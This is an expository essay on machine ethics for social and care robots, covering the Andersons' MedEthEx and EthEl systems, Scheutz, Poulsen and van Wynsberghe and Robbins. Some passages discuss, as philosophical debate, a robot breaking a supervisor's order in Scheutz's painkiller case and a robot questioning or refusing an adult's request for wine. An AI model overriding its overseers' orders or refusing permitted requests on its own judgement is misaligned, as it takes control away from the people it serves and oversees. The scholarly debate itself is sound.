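# Objections to controlling social robots with built-in ethical principles

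## Social robots, machine ethics and the three objections

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically by their own processing. One of its proposals is to give social robots ethical principles to reason with at run time (while they are operating). In a case from Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), an older person at home has drunk three glasses of wine and asks a helper robot to fetch a fourth. The wine may harm the person, but the person is an adult in their own home, and the robot's job is to fetch things. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot that brings the glass is "good", since it did what its user wanted, or whether the user has misused it. Should the robot choose its action by an ethical principle at all, and if so, which one? A duty to prevent harm counts against bringing the fourth glass,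 while a duty to respect the person's wishes counts in favour of it.

A social robot is a robot whose task involves interacting with people, for example as a companion, helper or carer. It need not look human. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, give as examples the humanoid Pepper and Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that responds when people interact with it. A care robot is one that people use to care for patients, older people or others who depend on help. Some robots are both, such as Paro at a patient's bedside, but a motorised arm that lifts a spoon to someone's mouth is a care robot and hardly a social one. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, separates the two classes in its statistics. Its *Definition Service Robots 2026* has one class for companions, whose main purpose is to interact with and entertain people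 at home, and another for care at home, which covers robotic wheelchairs and feeding aids. The IFR also includes machines with very little autonomy in the care class, on the ground that care may require or favour limited autonomy.

### What the robots do in 2026

Nobody has a good count of social robots. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million in 2025, with no separate figure for companions or carers. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) attributed 97% of consumer sales in 2024 to domestic tasks and counted 536 sales of robots for care at home. Both reports rely on suppliers' figures, and the IFR warns against comparing one year's report with another's. Social robots mostly prompt, fetch and talk. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a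 wheeled robot in New Hampshire that rolls into the living room several times a day to prompt a man with dementia to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. In a Shenzhen nursing home, Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *How large is China's companion robot market?*, watched robots recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess with residents. Developers at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing told Pan and Zhao (2026), in *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远*, a Xinhua report on robots for the old and the young, that present robots cannot look after older people who have lost the ability to care for themselves, and serve more to remind, to monitor from a distance and to call for help after a fall. Many of the robots that talk now run on large language models, programs that compute which words are most likely to come next and output them. Such a robot can answer the request for wine even though nobody wrote it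 a rule about wine.

### Machine ethics and robot ethics

Robot ethics studies how people ought to design, sell and use robots. Its duties fall on manufacturers, nurses, buyers and regulators. Machine ethics studies what a robot would have to represent and compute to act well. In the wine example, a robot ethicist might ask whether a company should sell a machine that serves alcohol to frail customers, while a machine ethicist might ask how the machine should weigh the request. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) calls machine ethics much the smaller of the two branches and dates its philosophical foundations to a 2005 symposium. Usage varies, and Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a standard text in machine ethics, calls its subject "robot ethics".

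Machine ethicists disagree about what they want. Poulsen and seven co-authors replied jointly to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but each answers separately within the paper. Adam Poulsen wants care robots to make ethical decisions so that they can fit care to each patient's values, but only in situations fixed in advance. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson would keep a human in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, treats machine ethics as a scientific question about whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and doubts that it is wise to deploy such machines.

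### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor classified machines by the role ethics plays in how they work, and most of the later debate uses his categories. The examples of the two lowest categories come from *Making Moral Machines*, a defence of moral robots by the philosopher Formosa and the computer scientist Ryan.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has ethically significant consequences. An ordinary kettle qualifies because it can burn someone's hand, though Formosa and Ryan remark that calling a kettle an "agent" stretches the word.

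An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to act acceptably although its program represents no ethical principles. A cash machine's code makes it pay out the correct sum, which is consistent with honesty, but nothing in the code represents honesty. The kettle moves up to this class if it has a circuit-breaker that cuts the power when it draws too much current.

An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles or values and uses them to choose actions. Formosa and Ryan compare it to a classic chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and calculates a good move from them. A robot that weighs duties would work similarly. It might have a duty to prevent harm and a duty to respect its user's choices. It would estimate how much fetching the wine or refusing to fetch it would satisfy or violate each duty, then take the action with the better balance. Philosophers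 call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the case at hand. The Andersons have built systems like this.

A full ethical agent has everything an explicit agent has, plus consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about things) and free will. Ordinary adult humans are the only example so far.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is less clear than the scheme suggests. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield classifies his own robot as an explicit agent. It simulates each possible action, evaluates the predicted consequences and selects an action using rules for minimising harm. Yet Winfield grants that the rules are hard-coded and that the robot cannot justify its choices afterwards, and he calls it an "ethical zombie". One could as easily call it an elaborate safety device. Formosa and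 Ryan concede that there will be marginal cases.

That uncertainty affects the central term in the dispute, artificial moral agent (AMA). Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define AMAs as robots that can work out what is morally right in a situation without a person guiding them at that moment, and whose reasoning aims at more than safety and security. The second condition excludes the cash machine and the circuit-breaker, and it may well exclude Winfield's robot if all it does is keep people from injury. Formosa and Ryan also reserve the term for explicit and full agents, but Poulsen and colleagues extend it to implicit ones. A critic and a defender of AMAs can therefore have quite different machines in mind.

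### Three ways of building one

In top-down approaches, designers start from a moral theory and write it into the robot's program. A utilitarian robot would estimate the total welfare expected from fetching the wine and from refusing, and choose the option with the higher total. A Kantian robot would test whether the rule behind its action could hold as a universal law without contradiction.

In bottom-up approaches, developers collect verdicts on many situations, from experts or from a crowd, and train a neural network to give similar verdicts on new ones, much as they would train a network to recognise cats. Nobody has to state the principle, so complaints about built-in principles apply less directly to bottom-up systems than to the others. Formosa and Ryan still count such a network as potentially an explicit ethical agent, which is slightly at odds with a definition based on explicit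 representation.

Hybrid approaches fix some principles in advance and leave the rest to learning. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots uses the rules of war as constraints, and another module can tighten them based on the results of earlier actions. The Andersons combine predefined duties with learning from experts' judgements. In the wine example, a designer might specify the two duties and use geriatric nurses' judgements on a few dozen similar requests to set the weight of each.

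### The three objections

Critics object that ethical principles can produce wrong actions in delicate social situations, that the systems built so far are crude, and that the work has little connection to how robots are designed. The publications behind these objections do not share a single position. Aimee van Wynsberghe wrote or co-wrote two of them, with different aims, and Winfield, who co-wrote another, builds ethical robots himself.

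The worry about misapplied principles rests on examples from van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Besides the wine example, they describe a couple drinking at home. An argument turns violent, and the woman tries to escape in her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and will not let the engine start. "Never drive after drinking" is a good rule in nearly every other case. A utilitarian might let her drive because it could save her life, but that judgment would change if she then hit somebody. This is not clearly an example of machine ethics going wrong, because a breathalyser lock does no moral reasoning, and one could say that the woman needed a machine that could recognise an exception. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also use their cases for a narrower purpose than the objection requires, which is to answer the claim that moral robots would prevent people from misusing them. They leave aside whether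 anyone can build an AMA. They find the reasons machine ethicists give for building AMAs inadequate, hold that the burden of proof now lies with the builders, and ask for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically.

The best evidence for the objection that built-in ethical principles are too crude comes from people who build the systems. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) presents a working model of an ethical controller and a formal check that it selects actions which keep humans from harm whenever it can. The language for programming the controller only ranks individuals by priority and then ranks outcomes. The paper calls this too simple for many situations, above all for the conflicts between privacy and reporting that arise with robots in the home. A robot would face such a conflict if it had to decide whether to tell a daughter about her father's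 drinking. Someone must also set the priorities beforehand, because the controller cannot derive them. These limitations are reported for only one system, and an old one. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue separately that ethical machinery is easy to corrupt. In three experiments using a shell game, they show that an ethical robot can easily be made competitive or even aggressive. Refining the robot's principles would not prevent this, since they argue that anyone can use the components an ethical robot needs to make an unethical one. They still advocate ethical robots, but conclude that preventing misuse is a task for legislation rather than engineering.

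The design objection is that machine ethics concentrates on what a robot computes at run time, when much of what matters about the robot is already settled: what it can lift, what it records and whom it alerts. Van Wynsberghe published two relevant papers in 2013, *Designing Robots for Care* and *A Method for Integrating Ethics into the Design of Robots*, so "van Wynsberghe (2013)" can mean either. They contribute a method called care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD), which *When Should We Use Care Robots?* summarises as a way of taking account of the values of care throughout the design process. A method for designing care robots well does not by itself show that robots should never reason about ethics, so the objection needs a further argument. Machine ethics is also not alone in its distance from practice, since *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports no known empirical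 study that has followed CCVSD either. Still, the method would move the decision about the wine to designers, who would have to ask, before any robot existed, what part an evening drink plays in this person's care, whether the robot should be able to fetch alcohol, and which decisions should stay with the person and the carers.

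## The case for giving robots explicit ethical principles

Proponents of explicit principles doubt that designers can foresee every ethical question a robot will face. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, made this argument for a general audience in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). In their example, two residents of an assisted-living home both want the television remote at eleven in the morning. The robot gives it to one of them and explains to the other that he got to watch his favourite programme the day before. The Andersons argue that nobody could list every such dispute beforehand, and that a robot that avoided every action with an ethical side would miss many chances to help. A robot with a principle about fair turns could apply it to the remote and also to a dispute nobody had listed, such as one over a new book.

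The robot could also cite the principle when a resident complained. The Andersons think people must be able to get such a justification to feel comfortable around autonomous robots, and that the public may reject the machines if it suspects they could behave unethically. They add that a machine could be more impartial than people, who tend to favour themselves and those close to them.

### Why several duties and not one

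Before turning to duties, the Andersons worked with the computer scientist Chris Armen to program hedonistic act utilitarianism, which measures welfare by pleasure and displeasure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen 2006) describes the program, JEREMY. For each action, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get (2 to −2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two figures for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. For the fourth glass of wine, a user might enter a mild and very likely pleasure for the drinker (1 × 0.8) and a severe but unlikely displeasure for the daughter who would have to deal with a fall (−2 × 0.2). Fetching the wine would then score 0.4.

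Utilitarian arithmetic is easy to compute, but Anderson and colleagues gave up on the theory because it conflicts with what most ethicists believe. It could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Ross left conflicts between these duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, so the theory needs a procedure for deciding which duty takes priority.

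### From ethicists' verdicts to a principle

Their method extracts the procedure from cases on which ethicists already agree. They tried it out with MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on one kind of dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, the health worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

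An ethicist scores each of the two actions on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scale runs from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the fullest satisfaction. On harm, for example, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the health worker could have prevented. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation, is under no outside pressure, and is sufficiently free of pain, drug effects and irrational fears. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because there are three possible levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy.

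The team gave the program four of them. Each figure below is the score of the action the ethicists preferred minus the score of the other action, so a positive number means the duty favours the preferred action.

| The patient refuses | Ethicists' verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a probably life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
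| a drug that only eases a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, convinced that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| simple surgery to remove a facial growth, out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The learning technique is inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each case supplies a positive example, and swapping its two actions supplies a negative one. The program looks for a rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. The rule it found makes an action preferable if the differences meet any one of four conditions:

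- Autonomy condition: autonomy favours the action by at least 3, whatever the other duties.
- Low-stakes condition: harm counts against the action by at most 1, benefit by at most 3 and autonomy by at most 1.
- Harm condition: harm favours the action by at least 1, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.
- Benefit condition: benefit favours the action by at least 3, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.

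Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The program derived the rule from the four cases; nobody wrote it in. The difference between the 1 in the harm condition and the 3 in the benefit condition also came from those cases, and it agrees with Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good.

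The rule also gave the answers ethicists would give in the other 14 cases. This is a modest success, because all 14 lie on the same small grid and the autonomy condition alone settles half of the 18. Still, it shows that expert judgments about this dilemma are orderly enough for a short rule to capture. If a new case contradicts the rule, the ethicists add it and the program revises the rule. The team borrowed this back-and-forth between cases and principles from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium.

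Applying such a rule to the wine is a stretch, because the program learned from refusals of treatment, but suppose the fourth glass would do some harm. If the first three have clouded the person's judgement, autonomy counts against questioning the request by only 2, and under the harm condition the robot should question it. If the choice is still fully autonomous, autonomy counts against questioning the request by 3, and the robot should fetch the glass. The decision therefore depends on whether three glasses of wine have impaired this person's choice. MedEthEx leaves that sort of question to a human user, which is one reason the team built an adviser first. Another was that the public would accept a machine that gives advice more easily than one that acts.

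### EthEl and the medication reminder

EthEl (short for "ethical elder care robot") acts on the principle itself. The Andersons programmed a first version into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can find a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. The doctor enters the time the patient should take the drug, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the drug could do, and how long that good would take to be lost. The robot recalculates the scores as time passes.

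Suppose a tablet is due at noon and missing it could do considerable harm, scored as 2, within eight hours. Assume also that the harm builds up steadily, and that reminding the patient or reporting a refusal each scores 2 points lower on autonomy than doing nothing. Every hour adds 0.25 to the harm score for reminding and takes 0.25 from the score for keeping quiet, so the difference grows by half a point an hour. At two o'clock it reaches 1, which meets the learned condition for harm, and the robot reminds the patient. If the patient refuses, the robot compares e-mailing the doctor with accepting the refusal in the same way, counting from the time of the refusal. It accepts the refusal for two hours and e-mails the doctor at four.

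Suppose that missing the tablet does the patient no harm but loses them a considerable benefit over the same eight hours. The benefit condition requires a difference of 3, so the robot waits six hours at each stage instead of two. If the tablet has only a modest benefit, the difference can never exceed 2, and the robot leaves the patient alone. These timings are illustrative, but they fit the pattern Scientific American describes, in which the robot contacts the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

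The inputs listed there describe only the drug, not the patient's reasons for refusing it, and the Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. Yet the antibiotic case shows how much the reasons matter, because none of the four conditions permits the robot to override a fully autonomous refusal, even when the patient will probably die.

### GenEth and the later eldercare robot

One dilemma with three duties is a narrow base for the principles of a robot that also has other tasks. Anderson and Anderson therefore built GenEth, a program that derives principles for any chosen domain through a dialogue with ethicists. They checked these principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the system's answers to dilemmas with those of ethicists. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz report in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the ethicists agreed with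 the system on 123 of 140 questions, about 88%.

The roboticist Vincent Berenz worked with the Andersons on a more capable eldercare robot. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) lists ten things the robot detects, including a low battery, the time for a medication reminder, a patient who has been immobile for a long time and a warning that the patient has ignored. The robot has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind, engage the patient, warn, notify an overseer, or look for a task. It scores each action on seven duties: honouring commitments, staying ready for use, avoiding harm, doing good, avoiding a lack of interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility. In the paper's worked example, every action scores 0 on the duties concerning harm, interaction and immobility. The other scores are as follows.

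| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good | Autonomy | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot uses the learned principle to compare the actions in pairs, sorts them from most to least preferable and carries out the top one, which here is to remind. The last column, which the robot does not use, shows that simple addition would leave three actions tied: charging, reminding and seeking a task. The principle breaks the tie by ranking a kept commitment above a charged battery or an extra good deed in this case. The team had already argued in the MedEthEx work that fixed weights for each duty cannot express such relations, so it chose logical rules.

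Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the approach in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot, which shows that a robot can run on a learned principle. The 88% figure shows that ethicists mostly agree with the verdicts such principles produce in situations described to them. Neither test measured whether residents would fare better with this robot than with an ordinary reminder device.

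### Leaving contested decisions to people

The method depends on ethicists agreeing, so the Andersons would leave contested decisions to a human. They do not expect this to exclude many decisions. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another, and a robot that works in one kind of place needs only the ethics of that place. Formosa and Ryan support this view in the case of health care, where they find broad though not universal agreement on the principles of bioethics.

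The Andersons are equally modest about the kind of agent they are building. In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they write that an ethical machine lacks the qualities that lead us to hold humans morally responsible. They consider this an advantage because they do not want a machine that can act unethically, and they want its designers and builders to be blamed for any bad behaviour. They think companies will inevitably build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, so somebody will have to work out how those machines should behave, but they do not claim that ethical machines themselves are inevitable.

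The position is attractive, but it requires someone to know in advance which situations are contested. Disputes over a television remote probably are not. Serving a fourth glass of wine could be contested for a customer who takes sleeping pills but not for others.

### Scheutz's argument from an open world

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, doubts that designers can know this. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, he argues that almost any everyday decision can become morally charged, because people will use robots in ways and places that nobody planned for. In his hypothetical examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat on top, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off; a baby doll cries so realistically that it makes a toddler cry; and a warehouse robot stops suddenly to avoid a worker, who runs into it. These machines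 all have safety measures, which makes them implicit ethical agents, but the measures fail in circumstances that their designers did not anticipate.

Scheutz then asks whether a few extra rules would solve the problem, and works through the obvious repairs:

- Give the robot a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, and doing nothing can also be wrong.
- Forbid inaction where it is wrong, and have the robot choose the best of the permitted actions. In some situations every option is forbidden.
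- Let the robot fall back on the action with the highest utility. An ordinary utility function does not reflect how serious a moral wrong is, and some rights should hold whatever the utility.
- Build moral values into the utility function. The designer must now decide how these values trade off against costs such as energy. No saving of battery power should stop a robot from carrying a badly wounded person to hospital, so the trade-off has to change with the situation, which is the problem the moral values were supposed to solve.

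Scheutz argues that even a perfect function would leave dilemmas, and he gives an example from a care robot's ordinary work. A largely immobile person wakes in excruciating pain and asks for painkillers. The robot has orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication, but the connection is down. It has information that the drug would be harmless, so it must either break the rule or let the person suffer. A human carer's decision might depend on how bad the pain was, and on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore a strict order and ability to justify this to the supervisor afterwards. Scheutz concludes that a robot similarly needs to recognise that a situation is morally charged and then reason with explicit representations of obligations, norms and values. He sees keeping autonomous robots out of society as the only other way to limit the harm, and considers it unrealistic.

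Some of the examples support this conclusion better than others. A gentler start-up routine would protect the cat without any moral reasoning. A designer could also authorise one dose of painkiller for times when the connection fails, but only after thinking of that case, and Scheutz argues that there will always be another case the designer has not thought of. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of the respondents in Poulsen and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion more directly. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, handing it to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role, so the decision that matters is whether to automate the task.

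Scheutz and the Andersons both want explicit ethical agents, but Scheutz's argument raises problems for the Andersons' method. He expects numerical values for costs and benefits to be missing exactly when a robot needs them, and EthEl cannot choose without its scores. The Andersons would also keep the robot out of decisions on which people disagree, while Scheutz wants it to be competent in dilemmas where human judgement varies. He offers no finished design for such a robot and grants that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of.

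### The shortage of carers

Adam Poulsen's reason for building moral robots is practical. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, start from a growing elderly population and a falling number of family and professional carers, which have led to calls for care robots. They say that designers, companies, professional codes and samples of potential users determine how good a robot's care is, all before the robot meets the patient. This leaves nobody to make the ethical decisions that a human carer makes in the course of the work.

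In his contribution to the joint reply, Poulsen explains why a shortage of carers calls for robots that can reason morally. He argues that good care depends on decisions a carer makes on the spot, within a relationship with a particular patient. A robot that stands in for the carer must make some of those decisions, or patients will get standard treatment regardless of what they value. For example, an elderly person's social life suffers if the robot cannot work out that the person needs company. Poulsen would not give this ability to a surgical robot, because ethical deliberation that interfered with the operation could injure the patient, and good design can make the robot safe. For care robots, he has proposed a design method that lets the robot make such choices during use, within fixed limits.

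A shortage of carers supports giving robots moral reasoning only to the extent that robots take over care that requires judgement. The robots of 2026 mostly prompt, fetch and talk, and have taken over little of that care. Poulsen's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what more capable care robots would need. A simpler alternative is to use robots for routine work so that the remaining carers have more time for care that requires judgement.

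### Top-down proposals

The Andersons rejected single-principle theories, including Kant's, as too simple to handle conflicts between duties. Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023) return to Kant in *Programmed to do good*. They object to robots that add up benefits and harms and pick the action with the best total. They argue that such a calculation can never morally justify an action, because no statement of fact, including one about what is useful to someone, settles what ought to be done. In their view, programmers who say that the circumstances dictated the robot's choice are hiding a decision they made themselves.

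They propose a two-part test in place of the calculation. Before acting, the robot simulates Kant's universal-law test on the rule behind the action (the "maxim"). It may act only if the result also agrees with the consensus from public discussion in the community where it works. The robot would learn this consensus from large collections of scientific publications and media releases, and its maxims would change as the discussion changed.

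Fink and colleagues call this a framework, and they supply no maxims, laws or working robot. They expect it to need a lot of data and computing power, with different data for each society. They also expect it to be expensive, and suggest funding it with a global tax on every robot sold. Kant's test is meant to bind all rational beings, but these robots would have different maxims in different communities, so public opinion seems to decide much of what the robots treat as moral. The result of the test also depends on how the maxim is worded. "Bring adults the drinks they ask for at home" could pass as a universal law, while "bring more alcohol to frail people who have already had three glasses" would not, even though both describe serving the same fourth glass of wine.

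Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* outlines another top-down approach, based on deontic logic, a formal language for what is obligatory, permissible or prohibited. A care robot with such rules would generally follow its user's orders, but it would also have to tell an intruder from a neighbour who heard a fall, and judge whether a person intends self-harm. Deontic logic can state what the robot should do in each case, but it does not help with the perception needed to tell the neighbour from the intruder.

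### The reasons still on offer

*Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, covers ten papers from 2017 to 2024 on whether anyone should build such machines. One paper, by Formosa and Ryan, openly favours developing them, two oppose it and seven take no side. These counts are a poor measure of support in the field, because a single reviewer chose the papers by following citations and gave priority to philosophical discussions over reports of building or programming moral machines. Work like the Andersons' therefore had little chance of being included.

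In the survey, the two most common reasons for building moral machines are that they are inevitable and that they would prevent harm and immoral use. Reiter and colleagues doubt that they are inevitable. They cite prohibitions on lethal autonomous weapons as evidence that policy can redirect a technology, and note that rules requiring human oversight could do the same for moral machines. On harm, they retell a case in which an armed thief attacks an elderly person in a park and the care robot must either stand by or disarm the thief, perhaps injuring him. They also cite the claim that a self-driving car could compare the possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash, which a human driver would not have time to do.

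The shortage of carers and the Andersons' argument that a robot should be able to justify its actions do more than the two leading reasons to explain why a social robot in particular would need principles. The survey tentatively recommends using artificial moral agents as aids to human ethical judgement and not as fully autonomous agents. That would favour a system like MedEthEx, which leaves the decision to a health worker, over one like EthEl.

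## Van Wynsberghe and Robbins: are there good reasons to build moral robots?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents (AMAs), reject each of them, and conclude that the builders must come up with better ones. They set aside arguments that nobody can build moral robots or that it would be wrong to, though most objections take one of these forms. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens, for example, argues that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should remain in the service of their owners.

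Van Wynsberghe and Robbins announce six reasons for building AMAs but discuss seven: AMAs are inevitable, they would prevent harm, they would cope with situations too complex for designers to foresee, the public would trust them, they would refuse immoral uses, they would reason better than people, and building them would teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think these reasons persuade mainly because writers combine them, arguing that robots are coming and can hurt us, so they need morals. They answer the points about harm and complexity by recommending safe design and restricted settings, and the point about misuse by asking who decides what misuse is. The other four reasons and the form of the argument need a closer look.

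### Who has to prove what

Even if all seven reasons for building moral robots fail, another might succeed. The shortage of carers, Adam Poulsen's main reason, is not among the seven. In their joint reply, Poulsen and colleagues stress that they do not all hold the reasons under attack, and several of them reject one or more. This helps the critics' case against those particular reasons, but it also means that refuting all seven would not refute the field's whole case for moral robots.

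It is also unclear why machine ethicists should bear a special burden of proof. Formosa and Ryan, answering a complaint about cost, say that we do not usually ask a field of research to prove that it is the best use of the money. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the stakes are unusually high because funders and the media give the work a lot of attention, and because moral robots would raise questions about whether they deserve rights or citizenship and whether they are responsible for what they do.

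The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies that this treats an AMA as a kind of artificial person, whereas he means a tool that carries out a task within moral constraints chosen by people. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense, in which questions of rights and responsibility do not arise. EthEl, the Andersons' medication robot, has no plausible claim to citizenship. The high stakes are therefore a much better reason to place a special burden of justification on full ethical agents, which nobody can build, than on EthEl. But anyone who wants to put a robot in a frail person's home and let it decide when to contact the doctor still has the ordinary burden of explaining why a robot should make that decision.

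### Inevitability and the moral-role dilemma

The machine ethicists Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach call artificial moral agents (AMAs) "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". They reason that robots will increasingly work in morally charged settings, such as hospitals and care homes, and will need moral abilities there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will increasingly work in such settings but dispute that they will need moral abilities to do so.

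Van Wynsberghe and Robbins begin with Scheutz's claim that the possibility of harm can make almost any everyday decision morally charged. By that standard, they argue, industrial robots that work near people would have to be artificial moral agents (AMAs), since such robots have injured and sometimes killed workers. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, which can lead to someone being blackmailed or denied a mortgage, every connected device in the house would also have to be an AMA, including the alarm clock and the kettle. They call this conclusion untenable.

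The view that even a kettle needs built-in ethics is untenable, but Scheutz is not committed to it. He writes about autonomous robots that choose between actions, which a kettle does not do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note this assumption when they quote him but overlook it when they discuss the kettle. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They object that although not every machine that can harm us needs built-in ethics, it doesn't follow that no machine does. Ben Byford, who runs a podcast on machine ethics, suggests that if a home network ever needed moral supervision, a single artificial moral agent at its hub could provide it, without any change to the kettle.

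The better argument starts from a therapy dog. A dog that visits a care home is in a morally charged situation, and it could hurt somebody. Its handlers therefore train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Being in a morally charged situation is one thing, and having a moral role is another. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins turn this distinction into a dilemma for anyone who says that AMAs are inevitable:

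- Suppose the claim is that robots in such settings will inevitably receive moral roles. That is false, because plenty of machines do valuable work there without one.
- Suppose instead that the robots will be there without moral roles. That is true but uninteresting, because hospitals already contain microwaves and coffee machines.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, as an example of useful work without a moral role. It looks for patterns in a caller's breathing and speech that are associated with a heart attack, and passes its estimate to the operator. A life may depend on the call, but the operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

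Poulsen responds to the dog example by suggesting that a dog that understood its patients' values would be a better therapy dog. He admits that the idea is outlandish. It also misses the point, because something can be desirable without being inevitable. The Andersons accept the distinction between situation and role. This barely weakens their position, since they never claimed that ethical machines were inevitable.

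Fossa's reply is the most searching. He argues in Poulsen and colleagues that Corti proves little because it is not autonomous, since no help is sent without the operator. It would become an AMA if the emergency service automated the whole job, including the moral judgements. Designers could then ignore the moral side of the job, build in a way to handle it, or program the machine to stop whenever a moral question came up. But a machine that stopped would no longer be autonomous, and few people would want it.

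Even this does not show that robots need explicit ethical principles. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the reply, thinks a fully automatic Corti could manage without them. In his view, Corti is not yet reliable enough about the facts. If it could recognise a heart attack as reliably as a cash machine counts money, it could send the ambulance itself under a few fixed rules, because its field of work is so narrow. He says the same of today's healthcare robots, whose designers can work out the right response to each need in advance. Rosas expects explicit moral reasoning to become necessary only when robots can learn about any subject and move freely, or perhaps when a care robot has to make a patient feel cared for.

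EthEl is a good test of the dilemma because it has a moral role. When a patient refuses a tablet, the robot decides whether and when to tell the doctor. This role is a design choice, since a designer could make EthEl more like Corti by having it report every refusal to a nurse, with an estimate of the likely harm, and leaving the decision to the nurse. However, this alternative needs a nurse with time to read the reports, and it tells the nurse about refusals that EthEl would not have reported.

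Formosa and Ryan give the example of a self-driving car that must brake or swerve before any person could react, so nobody could make the decision instead. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, answer that people decide whether to let such cars onto the road, and that a law could forbid them or require human control. They add that writers were already calling AMAs imminent in the mid-2000s. The car example is also of limited use for social robots, because there is usually time to telephone somebody about a missed tablet, although in Scheutz's case of the patient in pain the connection was down.

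The critics are right that moral robots are not inevitable. Winfield, who builds explicit ethical agents, agrees, though he considers implicit ones both inevitable and welcome. The philosopher Erica Neely disagrees with the critics because people tend to build things first and ask questions later. She may well be right about people, but as Formosa and Ryan concede, inevitability is not a reason in favour of building something. The dilemma shows that giving a robot a moral role is optional, but not that it is a mistake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that handing the operator's role to a machine would be "probably unnecessary and most likely harmful", but they offer no argument for this.

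### Would people trust a moral robot?

Some machine ethicists expect moral competence to make the public more willing to trust robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply first that public acceptance does not show that a technology is acceptable. People accept phones that track their location, for example, but the tracking may still be unacceptable. They then question whether anyone can trust a robot at all, arguing that people merely rely on machines. We feel betrayed when a friend lets us down but only disappointed when a car fails to start, because we do not credit the car with intentions.

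Perhaps the public should instead trust the algorithm, its designers or the process of development. The measures needed for this do not require a robot that reasons about ethics. For the public to trust the algorithm, its makers have to open it to inspection. The designers need a code of conduct, and the development process needs standards and certificates like those for fair-trade goods.

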